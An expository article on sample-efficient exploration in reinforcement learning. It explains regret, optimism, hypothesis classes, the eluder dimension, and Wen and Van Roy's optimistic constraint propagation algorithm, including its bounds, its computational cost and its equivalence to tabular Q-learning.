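# Provably efficient exploration with function approximation: how the hypothesis class changes the sample complexity of reinforcement learning

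## Reinforcement learning, exploration and hypothesis classes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with acting well in an environment whose rules the learner does not know. The learner tries actions, sees where they lead, collects rewards and adjusts its behaviour. It gets data only about what it tries, so it must split its effort between exploration (trying actions to find out what they do) and exploitation (repeating actions that have already brought rewards). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents this trade-off as central to learning by interaction.

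Most problems of practical interest have far more states than a learner could visit, so it must generalize, using what it saw in one state as evidence about another. It can do that only if it assumes something in advance about the function it is learning, and the number of trials it needs depends heavily on that assumption.

### The episodic problem

A learner interacts with an environment that has S states and A actions. It does so in repeated episodes of H periods, numbered t = 0 to H − 1, where H is called the horizon. In each period the learner observes the current state x, picks an action a, receives a reward $R_t(x,a)$ and moves to a new state x′. This set-up is called a finite-horizon Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state, action and period. A policy is a rule that names an action for every state and period.

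The function worth knowing is Q*. Its value $Q^\star_t(x,a)$ is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state x at period t and plays optimally from then on. A learner that knew Q* would have no planning left to do, because in each state it could simply take the action with the largest value. The Bellman equation ties each period to the next:

$$Q^\star_t(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_t(x,a) + \max_{a'} Q^\star_{t+1}(x',a')\big], \qquad Q^\star_H = 0.$$

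Anyone who knows the rules of the environment can solve this equation backward. The last period's values are the expected rewards. These values determine those one period earlier, and so on to the start. The Bellman backup applies the equation's right-hand side to any guess at the next period's values, not just Q*, to produce a guess for the current period.

### Suboptimal episodes and regret

An episode is suboptimal if its total reward falls short of the best attainable from its starting state. Wen and Van Roy (2013), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization*, define an algorithm's sample complexity as J(ε), the number of episodes that fall short by more than ε. Other papers use the term for the number of episodes a learner needs before it can output, with high probability, a policy within ε of optimal. Regret is the total shortfall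 over all N episodes.

A bound on J(ε) gives a bound on regret by simple arithmetic. If no single reward exceeds $\bar R$ in size, an episode can lose at most $2\bar R H$. Charge that much to each bad episode and at most ε to each of the others:

$$\text{Regret}(N) \le 2\bar R H \, J(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon N.$$

When ε = 0, the second term vanishes, so the regret of a learner with only finitely many suboptimal episodes stops growing.

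Noise usually rules out such a guarantee, since a learner that sees only noisy samples rarely becomes certain, and a bound at one fixed ε leaves a term εN that grows without limit. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill avoid this problem by bounding J(ε) for every ε at once, as Steier (2025) describes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. With rewards between 0 and 1 per period, regret is then at most a constant times $\int_0^H \min\{N, J(\varepsilon)\}\,d\varepsilon$. If J(ε) is C/ε² for some constant C, the integral is at most $2\sqrt{CN}$, which is the source of the √N in many results for noisy environments.

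The same theorem can differ by a factor of H depending on how rewards are scaled. Chen and colleagues let each period's reward range from 0 to 1, while Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, scale the whole episode's reward to that range.

### Noise, and the power to reset

In a deterministic system, a given state and action in a given period always produce the same reward and next state, so the learner can determine both from one visit. Noisy rewards slow learning because estimating an average reward to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² visits. But if the transitions stay deterministic and every episode starts in the same state, the learner can return to any state it has seen by replaying the same actions. With noisy transitions, the same actions can lead to different states, and in a large state space the learner may never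 see the same state twice. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, bases several impossibility results on this difficulty.

How the learner may collect data matters as much as noise does. Yin, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation*, distinguish three arrangements:

- Online access: the learner can only start an episode and follow it to the end.
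- Local access: it can also return to any state it has already seen, as when a simulator lets the user save and reload.
- Random access, which many authors call a generative model: it can ask for a sample from any state and action whatever.

Yin and colleagues use a simulated robot arm to illustrate the difference between random access and returning to saved states. A planner that chooses arbitrary positions and velocities often picks physically impossible combinations, in which objects pass through each other, whereas reloading a saved state always works. Chen and colleagues point out that random access removes the need for exploration and leaves only the problem of estimation.

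A learner with more access to the environment can imitate one with less, so an algorithm for online learning also runs on a simulator, and a proof that a problem is hard even with random access covers the online case. The converse fails, and *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a series of results in which local access provably helps with linear function approximation. As a practical example, *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) notes that Go-Explore, a program that did very well on hard-exploration Atari games, relies on local access. A "sample" is usually a single transition under random access, but online it is a whole episode of H transitions.

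Wen and Van Roy study online access to a deterministic system. With a fixed starting state, the learner can return to any state it has visited by replaying the same actions. This gives it something close to local access, except that each return takes one episode, and partly explains why their results are so much stronger than those that hold under noise.

### Why random exploration fails

Wen and Van Roy give an example with S states in a row, numbered 0 to S − 1, and a horizon H equal to S. Every episode starts at state 0. One action moves the learner a step to the right and the other moves it a step to the left, or leaves it in place at state 0. The learner receives a reward of 1 for each period it spends in the last state, which it cannot leave, and no reward in any other state. It can therefore earn a reward only by moving right in each of the first S − 1 periods, which brings it to the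 last state for the final period.

*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) lists ε-greedy and Boltzmann exploration among the most commonly used exploration schemes. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, except that with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. Boltzmann exploration draws every action at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the estimated values. If the estimates start at zero, they stay there until the first reward arrives, so both schemes choose left or right with equal probability at each step. The expected wait for that reward is $2^{S-1}$ episodes. For 50 states and horizon 50, that is about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ episodes, and the chance of finding the reward within the first 1,500 is about three in a trillion. Better features do not help, because any linear fit predicts zero when every observed reward is zero.

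The chain is one of several similar problems. Foster and Rakhlin use a "combination lock", in which one wrong action ends the run, and get the same exponential sample complexity in H. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) uses a "deep-sea" version, in which a chest in the far corner of a grid may hold treasure or a bomb. In all of these problems, the learner has to commit to a sequence of actions to learn anything, and independent random choices almost never produce that sequence.

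The exponential wait is a worst case for a learner that starts with no preference between the actions and no knowledge of the rules. Neural networks can break the first assumption by accident. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) reports that ε-greedy did solve a chain in which the correct action had the same label in every state, because a network easily comes to predict one action everywhere. Shuffling the labels from state to state made the problem much harder. Wen and Van Roy cite work that relaxes the second assumption. The learner knows the transitions but not the rewards, and schemes similar to Boltzmann exploration achieve regret polynomial in S and H.

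### Optimism, and how to lose it

The remedy on the chain is to start every estimate at 1 instead of 0. Untried actions then look attractive, and the learner keeps trying them until experience lowers their estimates.

A short identity explains why this works in general. Jamieson, in *Bellman Rank*, a lecture at the University of Washington, derives it by following one episode from start to finish. Suppose the learner holds estimates $\hat Q$ and always takes the action with the highest one. Then

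$$\text{predicted reward} - \text{expected reward} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q_t(x_t,a_t) - R_t(x_t,a_t) - \max_{a'} \hat Q_{t+1}(x_{t+1},a')\big].$$

Each term on the right is a Bellman residual, the amount by which the estimates violate the Bellman equation at a state the learner visits. If the prediction is optimistic, meaning at least as high as the best attainable reward, the sum is also an upper bound on how far the learner's reward falls short of that best. So if an optimistic learner does badly, it must have visited a state in the same episode where its estimates were inconsistent, and it can correct them there.

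On the chain, suppose the learner keeps a separate estimate for every period, state and action and, after each episode, replaces the estimates along its path with their Bellman backups. Every estimate it can reach is 0 or 1. An episode without reward had a predicted return of 1 and an actual return of 0, so at least one estimate on its path must drop from 1 to 0. Estimates never rise, so each can drop only once. With 50 states and a horizon of 50, there are 2,550 reachable combinations of period, state and action, so the learner has at most 2,550 episodes without reward, compared with about 560 trillion for a learner that chooses actions by coin toss.

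With noise, the same idea requires adding a bonus to each estimate so that the sum stays above the true value with high probability. In the standard construction, which Foster and Rakhlin describe, the bonus shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits.

Generalization can undermine this. Suppose that, to save time, the learner on the chain uses one shared estimate for all states in the final period. Its first episode ends far from the reward and earns nothing, so the shared estimate drops to 0. This also lowers the estimate for the last state, which the learner has never visited and which gives a reward of 1. The learner then has no incentive to go there. Wen and Van Roy's algorithm, optimistic constraint propagation, avoids this by acting on the highest value allowed by any candidate function consistent with the data.

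### Hypothesis classes

The hypothesis class is the set of candidate functions in which the learner looks for Q*. One example is the set of all weighted sums of d given features, where a feature is a function that assigns a number to each state-action pair.

A class is realizable if it contains Q*. Wen and Van Roy call this case "coherent" and the opposite case "agnostic". In a linear system with quadratic cost, Q* is quadratic (a result from control theory), so the class of quadratic functions is realizable. When Q* lies outside the class, the approximation error δ is the largest gap, over all states, actions and periods, between Q* and the closest member of the class. For example, if every function in the class gives the same value to two states whose true values are 0 and 1, the best shared value is ½, so δ is ½.

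Bellman completeness is a stronger condition than realizability, requiring that the Bellman backup of every function in the class is also in the class. The class of all value tables satisfies it trivially, since the backup of a table is a table. Adding functions to a class always preserves realizability but can easily break completeness. For example, a class containing only Q* is complete because Q* is its own backup. If an arbitrary function is added, the class is still realizable, but it is complete only if it also contains the backup of that function.

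The distinction matters for algorithms that work backward from the last period and fit each period's values to a backup of the next period's. If the backup falls outside the class, the fit is wrong even with unlimited data, and the error carries over to the preceding period. For deterministic systems, Wen and Van Roy assume only realizability and bound the number of suboptimal episodes by the eluder dimension of the class. Foster and Rakhlin collect results showing that realizability alone is not enough in noisy systems, and many later theorems assume completeness or something stronger. This is a practical drawback because, as Steier remarks, completeness can rarely be checked.

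Seven kinds of class, all from Wen and Van Roy's list, cover most of what theorists have studied:

| Class | What a member looks like |
|---|---|
| Full table | any assignment of values to the S·A·H combinations of state, action and period |
| Polytope | a table that satisfies linear inequalities known in advance |
| Quadratics of linear control | for each period, a positive semidefinite quadratic in the state and action variables |
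| Finite list | one of a fixed number of fully specified candidates |
| Span of features | for each period, a weighted sum of d features |
| Sigmoid of features | the same sum z, squeezed between 0 and 1 by the function $e^z/(1+e^z)$ |
| Sparse combination | a weighted sum of d features in which at most s weights differ from zero |

The sigmoid suits tasks whose only reward comes at the end and lies between 0 and 1. State aggregation, which sorts states and actions into M disjoint cells and gives each cell one value, is a special case of the span of features. It is also the case for which Wen and Van Roy prove a guarantee when δ is greater than zero.

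## The eluder dimension and optimistic constraint propagation

The seven classes differ in how many values of Q* a learner must see before it can infer the rest. The number of functions in a class does not reliably predict this. Two points identify a straight line even though there are infinitely many lines, while a class of only a thousand functions can leave a learner uncertain after 998 observations. The eluder dimension measures how long this uncertainty can last, and it is an upper bound on the number of episodes in which Wen and Van Roy's algorithm acts suboptimally.

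### Dependence and independence

Let z be a triple of state, action and period, and let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the hypothesis class. Wen and Van Roy call z *dependent* on a set of triples if any two functions in $\mathcal{Q}$ that agree at every triple in the set also agree at z. Otherwise, z is *independent* of the set. If z is dependent on the set, a learner that knows Q* on the set can deduce Q* at z without visiting it.

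The eluder dimension, written $\dim_E[\mathcal{Q}]$, is the length of the longest sequence of triples in which each triple is independent of those before it.

For straight lines, two distinct points are independent and every later point depends on them, so the dimension is 2. For weighted sums of features, independence means linear independence of the feature vectors. The definition applies to any set of functions, linear or not.

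The name comes from Russo and Van Roy's *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (2013). They imagine a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters but must tell them something new each time. The eluder dimension corresponds to the number of statements she can make before the reporters can work out her position.

Because the definition takes the longest sequence, it reflects the least helpful order of questions. Consider the functions on the numbers 1 to 1,000 that start at 0 and switch permanently to 1 at some point, including the function that is 1 everywhere and the one that never switches. Binary search finds the switching point in at most ten questions. But someone who asks for the value at 1, then 2, then 3, and gets 0 every time still cannot predict the next answer, so the eluder dimension is 1,000.

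The eluder dimension depends only on the function class. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) points out that other complexity measures for reinforcement learning also depend on the environment's transitions, such as the Bellman eluder dimension, which comes up in connection with finite hypothesis classes. Removing functions from a class can never raise its eluder dimension, so using correct prior knowledge to rule functions out cannot worsen a bound based on it.

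### A version with a scale

With noisy data a learner never knows a value exactly, so it cannot check whether two functions agree with Q* at a point, only whether they come close. Russo and Van Roy therefore define dependence at a scale ε. They work with bandits, which are problems with a single period, so their inputs are actions. An action a is ε-dependent on $a_1,\dots,a_n$ if every pair of functions f, f′ in the class $\mathcal{F}$ with

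$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(a_i)-f'(a_i)\big)^2}\le\varepsilon$$

also satisfies $f(a)-f'(a)\le\varepsilon$. Otherwise a is ε-independent of them. The dimension at scale ε, $\dim_E(\mathcal{F},\varepsilon)$, is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every action is ε′-independent of its predecessors. Allowing the larger ε′ ensures that the dimension never falls as the scale gets finer.

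The exact dimension and the dimension at a given scale can be quite different. Take the functions θx, with one unknown weight θ between −1 and 1 and inputs x between 0 and 1. The function's value at any nonzero input determines θ, so the exact dimension is 1. At scale 0.01 the dimension is 17. The longest sequence starts with an input just above 0.005, where the values of two functions can differ by slightly more than 0.01, and the inputs then increase. An input is independent of the earlier ones only if its square exceeds the sum of their squares. That sum therefore more than doubles with each new input, and an 18th input would have to be larger than 1, which is outside the allowed range.

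For d features, the scaled dimension is of order d log(1/ε), and Li and colleagues include a proof that the logarithm is unavoidable. Scaling can increase the dimension more for finite classes. Their exact dimension is at most the number of functions minus one, but Li and colleagues note that the scaled dimension can be as large as the number of *pairs* of functions.

### Parameters, covering numbers and VC dimension

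For linear classes, the eluder dimension nearly equals the number of parameters. Li and colleagues give examples of other classes in which it is exponentially larger or exponentially smaller.

One example is the class of parities on k binary inputs. Each function returns +1 or −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of inputs in a chosen subset are on. There are $2^k$ such functions, but the eluder dimension is only k, because parity is a linear function in arithmetic modulo 2. Writing the class as weighted sums of features takes at least $2^{k/2}-1$ features, even if an increasing function can then be applied to the sum. With 40 inputs, that is about a million features for a class whose eluder dimension is 40.

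The opposite happens with rectified linear units, the building blocks of many neural networks, which return a weighted sum of the inputs plus an offset if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a unit can be zero on the whole unit sphere except a small cap, and the number of caps that fit on the sphere without containing one another's centres grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 20 inputs (21 parameters), a parameter vector of Euclidean length at most 1 and a scale of 0.01, Li and colleagues' lower bound on the eluder dimension is about 9.5 × 10¹³.

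Covering numbers measure how many functions it takes to approximate the whole class. The covering number at scale α is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within α of one of them everywhere. For a finite list and a small enough α, it is simply the number of functions. For functions with two possible values, this restricts the exact eluder dimension only loosely:

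$$\log_2|\mathcal{Q}|\le\dim_E[\mathcal{Q}]\le|\mathcal{Q}|-1.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because every point outside a longest independent sequence depends on that sequence. A function's values on the sequence therefore determine the whole function, and $m$ points with two possible values each can distinguish at most $2^m$ functions. So every infinite class of this kind has infinite eluder dimension. *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* (Hanneke, 2024) includes this fact among several elementary relations.

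Both ends of the range occur. The 1,024 parities on ten inputs have dimension 10. A class of 1,024 indicator functions on 1,024 inputs, each equal to 1 at its own input and 0 elsewhere, has dimension 1,023, because a learner that tries the inputs one by one may see only zeros until a single candidate is left. The two classes have identical covering numbers at every scale below ½.

The indicators also separate the eluder dimension from the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs on which a class can produce every pattern of zeros and ones. Finite VC dimension is exactly what makes a class learnable from labelled random examples, as Li recounts. The indicators have VC dimension 1, since no function in the class equals 1 at two inputs. Predicting from random examples is correspondingly easy: with n inputs, a learner that always answers 0 is wrong only one time in n.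 A learner that wants the reward has to find the one input where the answer is 1. Russo and Van Roy explain the difference as one between information that an observation *could* give and information that it is sure to give. A 1 would settle everything, but a 0 rules out only one function. (They state the eluder dimension of this class as n, though their definition gives n − 1.)

Indicators and switching functions are the only two patterns that can make the eluder dimension of a two-valued class large. Li and colleagues use Ramsey theory to prove that a class containing neither pattern at a length greater than $m$ has dimension at most $4^m$. Their result uses a slightly smaller variant of the dimension, in which one function of each pair stays the same throughout the sequence.

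### The algorithm step by step

Optimistic constraint propagation (OCP) starts with the whole hypothesis class and deletes functions that its experience rules out. Let $\mathcal{Q}_j$ be the set of functions that survive at the start of episode j. The full procedure appears in the conference version of the work, by Wen and Van Roy, in *Efficient Exploration and Value Function Generalization in Deterministic Systems*. In each period t, the learner is in some state $x_t$ and does the following:

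1. For each action, it finds the highest value that any function in $\mathcal{Q}_j$ gives to that action, and it takes the action $a_t$ for which this value is largest.
2. It observes the reward $r_t$ and the next state $x_{t+1}$.
3. It computes an upper and a lower bound on the value of what it has just done:

$$U_t=r_t+\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}_j}\max_a Q_{t+1}(x_{t+1},a),\qquad L_t=r_t+\inf_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}_j}\max_a Q_{t+1}(x_{t+1},a).$$

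4. It records the constraint $L_t\le Q_t(x_t,a_t)\le U_t$.

In the last period no later rewards remain, so both bounds equal $r_t$. After the episode, OCP deletes every function that violates a new constraint, leaving $\mathcal{Q}_{j+1}$. If Q* lies outside the class, constraints can contradict each other and OCP has to drop some, which is relevant to state aggregation.

The upper bound is the observed reward plus the highest value that any surviving function assigns to the next state, and the lower bound is the reward plus the lowest. In a full table the lower bounds make no difference, because OCP acts only on the highest values and a constraint on one entry does not affect any other. The lower bounds matter when the learner generalizes. For example, if the class forces two actions to have opposite values, a lower bound of 1 on one action's value implies an upper bound of −1 on the other's.

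OCP deletes functions only at the end of an episode, so what it observes in the last period cannot affect the bounds for earlier periods until the next episode. With a tabular class, information moves back only one period per episode. If the class links values in different periods, the information can reach earlier periods at once.

### A two-action example

Suppose every episode starts in the same state and lasts two periods. In the first period, the learner chooses between action L, which leads to a state with reward 0, and action R, which leads to a state with reward 1. The first period gives no reward, and the second involves no choice. The learner knows that all values lie between 0 and 1, and it takes L when the two actions look equally good.

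The first hypothesis class is the full table, which has a separate value for each of the two actions and each of the two later states, four in total. The second class gives each action the same value as the state it leads to, which leaves two free values. This class is realizable because the first period has no reward.

| Episode | Full table | Class with shared values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes L, earns 0; learns that the state after L is worth 0 | Takes L, earns 0; learns that this state, and so L itself, is worth 0 |
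| 2 | Takes L, earns 0; learns that L is worth 0 | Takes R, earns 1; learns that the state after R, and so R itself, is worth 1 |
| 3 | Takes R, earns 1; learns that the state after R is worth 1 | Takes R, earns 1 |
| 4 | Takes R, earns 1; learns that R is worth 1 | Takes R, earns 1 |

With the table, the learner chooses L twice. The first episode shows that the state after L is worthless, but OCP computed the upper bound for L before this discovery, so the bound is still 1 and the tie goes to L again. The shared values remove this delay, so the learner wastes one episode instead of two.

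The eluder dimensions are 4 and 2, which match the number of episodes in which each learner learns something new. Half of those episodes happen to be optimal, so the learners waste 2 episodes and 1 episode respectively. If ties went to R, neither learner would waste any.

### Why suboptimal episodes must run out

Wen and Van Roy prove that if the class $\mathcal{Q}$ contains $Q^*$, OCP acts suboptimally in at most $\dim_E[\mathcal{Q}]$ episodes, in any deterministic system and for any sequence of starting states.

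The first step is to show that OCP never deletes Q*. Suppose Q* remains at the start of an episode. In the last period, the constraint sets the value equal to the observed reward, which is the value under Q*. In an earlier period, $U_t$ uses the highest value that any remaining function gives to the next state. Since Q* is one of those functions, $U_t$ is at least the true value, and by the same reasoning $L_t$ is at most the true value. Q* therefore satisfies all the new constraints and remains for the next episode. This step requires a deterministic system because it treats the observed reward and next state as the only possible ones.

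The rest of the proof uses a list of triples at which every surviving function agrees with Q*. The list starts empty, and each triple on it is independent of those before it. OCP itself does not need the list. The proof considers two kinds of episode.

In some episodes, every triple the learner visits depends on the list. All surviving functions agree with Q* at these triples, so the optimistic value of each action taken is its true value. No other action in the same state has a higher optimistic value, and no action's true value exceeds its optimistic value. The learner therefore chooses a best action in every period, and the episode is optimal.

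In each remaining episode, at least one visited triple is independent of the list. Every triple visited after the last independent one depends on the list, so by the argument just given, the surviving functions assign the next state exactly its optimal value. The bounds $U_t$ and $L_t$ then coincide, and the new constraint fixes the value of the last independent triple at Q*. If that triple belongs to the final period, the reward fixes its value directly. The triple then joins the list. By the definition of the eluder dimension, the list can never contain more than $\dim_E[\mathcal{Q}]$ triples, so there are at most that many episodes of this kind, and they include every suboptimal episode.

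The proof does not need Bellman completeness because OCP only deletes functions and never looks for a member of the class that matches a backup. With noisy transitions, the proof fails at the step that fixes a new value, because the value of a triple is then an average over several possible next states and a visit reveals only one of them.

With rewards of size at most $\bar R$, the conversion from suboptimal episodes to regret, taken at ε = 0, gives

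$$\text{Regret}(N)\le 2\bar R H\dim_E[\mathcal{Q}]$$

for every number of episodes N. The bound contains neither S nor A, although for some classes, such as the full table, the dimension itself depends on them.

The theorem limits the number of suboptimal episodes but not when they occur. If the starting state changes between episodes, OCP may play optimally for a million episodes and then fail in a part of the system it has not seen before. This cannot happen with a fixed starting state and a fixed tie-breaking rule. An episode that adds nothing to the list also deletes no functions, so the learner repeats it forever. All suboptimal episodes therefore fall within the first $\dim_E[\mathcal{Q}]$ episodes.

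Wen and Van Roy tested the bound on the 50-state chain with a hypothesis class for which the bound is 1,000 suboptimal episodes. OCP took about 900 episodes to learn to reach the reward.

### The matching lower bound

No algorithm can improve on this bound for every class. For any learning algorithm, any horizon and any integer K ≥ 1, Wen and Van Roy construct a class of eluder dimension K and a system whose Q* belongs to it. In that system, the algorithm plays at least K suboptimal episodes and its regret reaches $2\bar R HK$.

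The system has K pairs of states, and each of the first K episodes starts in a new pair. The learner's first action takes it to one of the pair's two states, where it stays until the episode ends. One choice earns $\bar R$ in every period and the other earns $-\bar R$. The class has a separate unknown number for each pair, and the values of the two choices are opposite multiples of it, so the learner cannot use what it learns about one pair to predict the next. After the learner chooses, an adversary assigns the negative rewards to that choice, so the learner earns $-\bar R H$ when it could have earned $\bar R H$.

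An adversary can predict every choice a deterministic algorithm will make, so a system fixed in advance can cause as many mistakes as one that adapts to those choices. A learner that instead tosses a coin in every new pair makes only K/2 mistakes on average in the first K episodes, whatever the rewards are. Wen and Van Roy state their result for the choices a randomized learner actually makes, with the rewards set in response.

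The lower bound shows that *some* class of each dimension is this hard, but other classes with a large dimension can be easy to learn. Suppose there is one period, and one of n ordinary actions earns 1 while the others earn 0. An additional action, a signpost, earns i/(2n), where i is the number of the good action. A learner that ignores the signpost may try n − 1 actions before it knows which one is good, so the eluder dimension is n − 1. A learner that takes the signpost first wastes only one episode. OCP never takes it, because the signpost earns at most ½ and any untried ordinary action might earn 1, so OCP can waste n − 1 episodes.

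Li and colleagues cite several papers that found guarantees based on the eluder dimension too loose for particular problems. They also cite a later measure, the decision-estimation coefficient, which its authors proved is necessary and sufficient for sample-efficient interactive learning.

### Noisy rewards in bandits

Russo and Van Roy proved the corresponding result for bandits with noisy rewards. Their learner cannot delete a function for missing one observation, so it keeps every function whose predictions are close enough to those of the least-squares fit. Closeness here means that the squared differences over all past actions sum to at most some number β. The learner then takes the action with the highest value among the functions it has kept. Over N rounds, up to logarithmic factors, its regret is of order

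$$\sqrt{\dim_E(\mathcal{F},N^{-2})\cdot\log \mathrm{cov}(\mathcal{F},N^{-2})\cdot N},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}(\mathcal{F},\alpha)$ is the covering number at scale α. The result assumes that average rewards lie in a bounded range and that large noise is very rare.

The covering number affects the bound through β. When a class contains many functions, some wrong ones will fit the noise by luck, and the learner must keep more functions to be confident that the true one is among them. For a finite class, β is proportional to the logarithm of the number of functions. OCP's bound has no such term because a deterministic system has no noise to fit.

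The eluder dimension limits how often the learner can take an action about which it is still very unsure. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, give the proof. Suppose two of the functions it has kept differ by more than ε at the chosen action. Since both are close to the least-squares fit, the squared differences between them over all past actions sum to at most 4β. Now look for separate groups of past actions on which the new action is ε-dependent. In each group the two functions must differ by more than ε² in total squared difference, or else they would have been close at the new action as well. There are therefore fewer than 4β/ε² such groups. A group made up of successively independent actions can have at most $\dim_E(\mathcal{F},\varepsilon)$ members, so sorting the uncertain actions into such groups gives

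$$\text{rounds with uncertainty above }\varepsilon\;\le\;\Big(\frac{4\beta}{\varepsilon^2}+1\Big)\dim_E(\mathcal{F},\varepsilon).$$

An independent point may thus need about 4β/ε² visits, whereas OCP needs only one well-timed visit. If the dimension is about the same at every scale, the count has the form C/ε², where $C = 4\beta\dim_E$. The earlier formula $2\sqrt{CN}$ then gives $4\sqrt{\beta\dim_E N}$, the main term in Russo and Van Roy's bound.

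For d linear features, the bound is d√N up to logarithms, which they note is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Some nonlinear classes allow a better bound. Bakhtiari and Ayoub (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, show that the ordinary dimension cannot yield bounds that shrink when the best achievable loss is small, and they replace it with a localised version. The change matters mainly for sigmoids. For noisy problems with many periods, *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* gives a regret bound that also depends on the eluder dimension and log covering numbers.

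Posterior sampling, which draws a function at random in proportion to its plausibility given the data and takes the best action for that function, has the same order of regret on average. Russo and Van Roy compared the two approaches in simulations with ten features, 100 actions and 1,000 rounds. An optimistic algorithm with theoretically justified confidence sets had an average regret of 339.7, while posterior sampling had 97.5. When they tuned the width of the confidence sets by hand instead, an optimistic algorithm reached 68.9. The first algorithm's high regret evidently came from confidence sets that were much too wide, rather than from optimism itself.

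### The cost of computing

Every step of OCP involves finding the largest or smallest value over the surviving functions, which can be hard. It is manageable when the class is a polytope and there are few actions. If the polytope has dimension d, a vector of d numbers describes each function, and each constraint is a pair of linear inequalities in them. Finding the highest value of an action is then a linear program, which standard algorithms solve efficiently. OCP solves one program per action to choose an action and another per action to find the upper bound. The lower bound takes a single program with A extra inequalities, and checking the constraints for consistency takes up to one more program per constraint.

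With c constraints and B bits per number, Wen and Van Roy bound the work at

$$O\big((A+c)\,c\,d^{4.5}B\big)$$

operations per period. This is polynomial but not necessarily cheap. With 100 dimensions, 100 constraints, ten actions and 32-bit numbers, the expression comes to about 3.5 × 10¹⁴, before any constant factor. It is a worst-case figure, and some classes need much less. For state aggregation with M cells in total, the cost per period is of order c + A + M.

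If no constraints are discarded, c grows by H in every episode. When Q* is in the class, OCP can keep only constraints that reduce the eluder dimension of the remaining set of functions. It then needs at most $\dim_E[\mathcal{Q}]$ constraints beyond those that define the class, and the bound on suboptimal episodes still holds. Wen and Van Roy say their computation formula covers linear control, but the formula includes the number of actions, and actions in linear control are continuous, so finding the best one requires a separate method.

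For a general class, there may be no efficient method. The surviving functions can form an irregular set over which even one maximization is intractable, and choosing among many actions can be intractable too. For sparse combinations, for example, the surviving set is a union of separate pieces, one for each choice of s features out of d. With s = 10 and d = 100, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ pieces, and a direct search would have to solve a linear program on every piece that is still possible. The bound on suboptimal episodes still holds for such a class because it limits the number of episodes, not the computation within them.

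## Tables, polytopes and linear systems with quadratic cost

The full table, the polytope and the quadratics of linear control all have an eluder dimension equal to their number of free parameters. OCP therefore acts suboptimally in at most as many episodes as the class has free parameters. For the same physical system, this limit can be a few hundred episodes with one class and millions with another. Noise multiplies the number of trials needed with a table, but still permits a very simple kind of exploration in linear control.

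### On a table, OCP is Q-learning

A table has SAH entries. Two tables can agree on all but one entry, so no entry depends on the others and the eluder dimension is SAH. With 100 states, ten actions and a horizon of 20, OCP acts suboptimally in at most 20,000 episodes.

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps one estimate per entry. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken toward the reward plus the best estimate for the next state:

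$$Q_t(x,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_t(x,a)+\alpha\big[r+\max_{a'}Q_{t+1}(x',a')\big].$$

Wen and Van Roy prove that OCP on a table is the same as Q-learning with learning rate α = 1 and every estimate initialized to infinity.

In a table, only OCP's upper bounds matter. After a visit, OCP replaces the highest value the entry could still take with the new upper bound $U_t$ if $U_t$ is smaller. Since $U_t$ is the quantity in square brackets, the only difference is that OCP takes the smaller of the old and new values, while Q-learning with α = 1 always takes the new one. The two rules agree because $U_t$ is never larger than the old value. This is obvious when the old value is infinite. A finite old value came from an earlier visit with the same reward and next state, because the system is deterministic. The estimates for that next state have not risen since, so $U_t$ cannot be larger than the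 old value.

OCP updates at the end of each episode and Q-learning updates after every step, but the timing makes no difference because the update for period t uses only estimates for period t + 1, which the learner has not yet changed in that episode.

If the estimates start at infinity and the starting state is fixed, the learner explores until every entry it can reach is finite. An entry stays infinite until every action in the next state has a finite estimate, and each exploratory episode makes exactly one entry finite. On the 50-state chain from the introduction, the learner therefore goes 2,499 episodes without reward, however it breaks ties. If the reward per episode is known to be at most 1 and the estimates start at 1 instead, a learner that breaks ties to the right reaches the reward in the first episode.

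A table of Q-values also wastes information when the rules of the system are the same in every period. Q* still changes from period to period because less time remains, so the table needs H entries for each state and action. A learner that records rewards and transitions instead needs to try each pair only once. If it is optimistic, every suboptimal episode contains at least one untried pair, so at most SA episodes are suboptimal. *Sharp Variance-Dependent Bounds in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and Du, 2023) notes that the best possible regret in this setting is of order SA when an episode's total reward is at most 1.

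### Why noise makes a table expensive

OCP is no longer equivalent to Q-learning when rewards are random. Suppose an action in the last period gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise. Q-learning with α = 1 sets the action's value to the latest reward. In OCP, different rewards create conflicting constraints, and the constraint with the smallest upper bound takes priority, so a single reward of 0 fixes the action's value at 0 permanently. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (Wu, Sekhari and colleagues, 2025) points out that OCP fails to converge with random rewards.

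A learner facing noise has to average, and there is a limit to how well any averaging scheme can do. Suppose each period's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the transition probabilities may differ between periods. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove that the worst-case regret of every algorithm is then at least of order

$$\sqrt{H^3SAN}$$

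once N is large enough.

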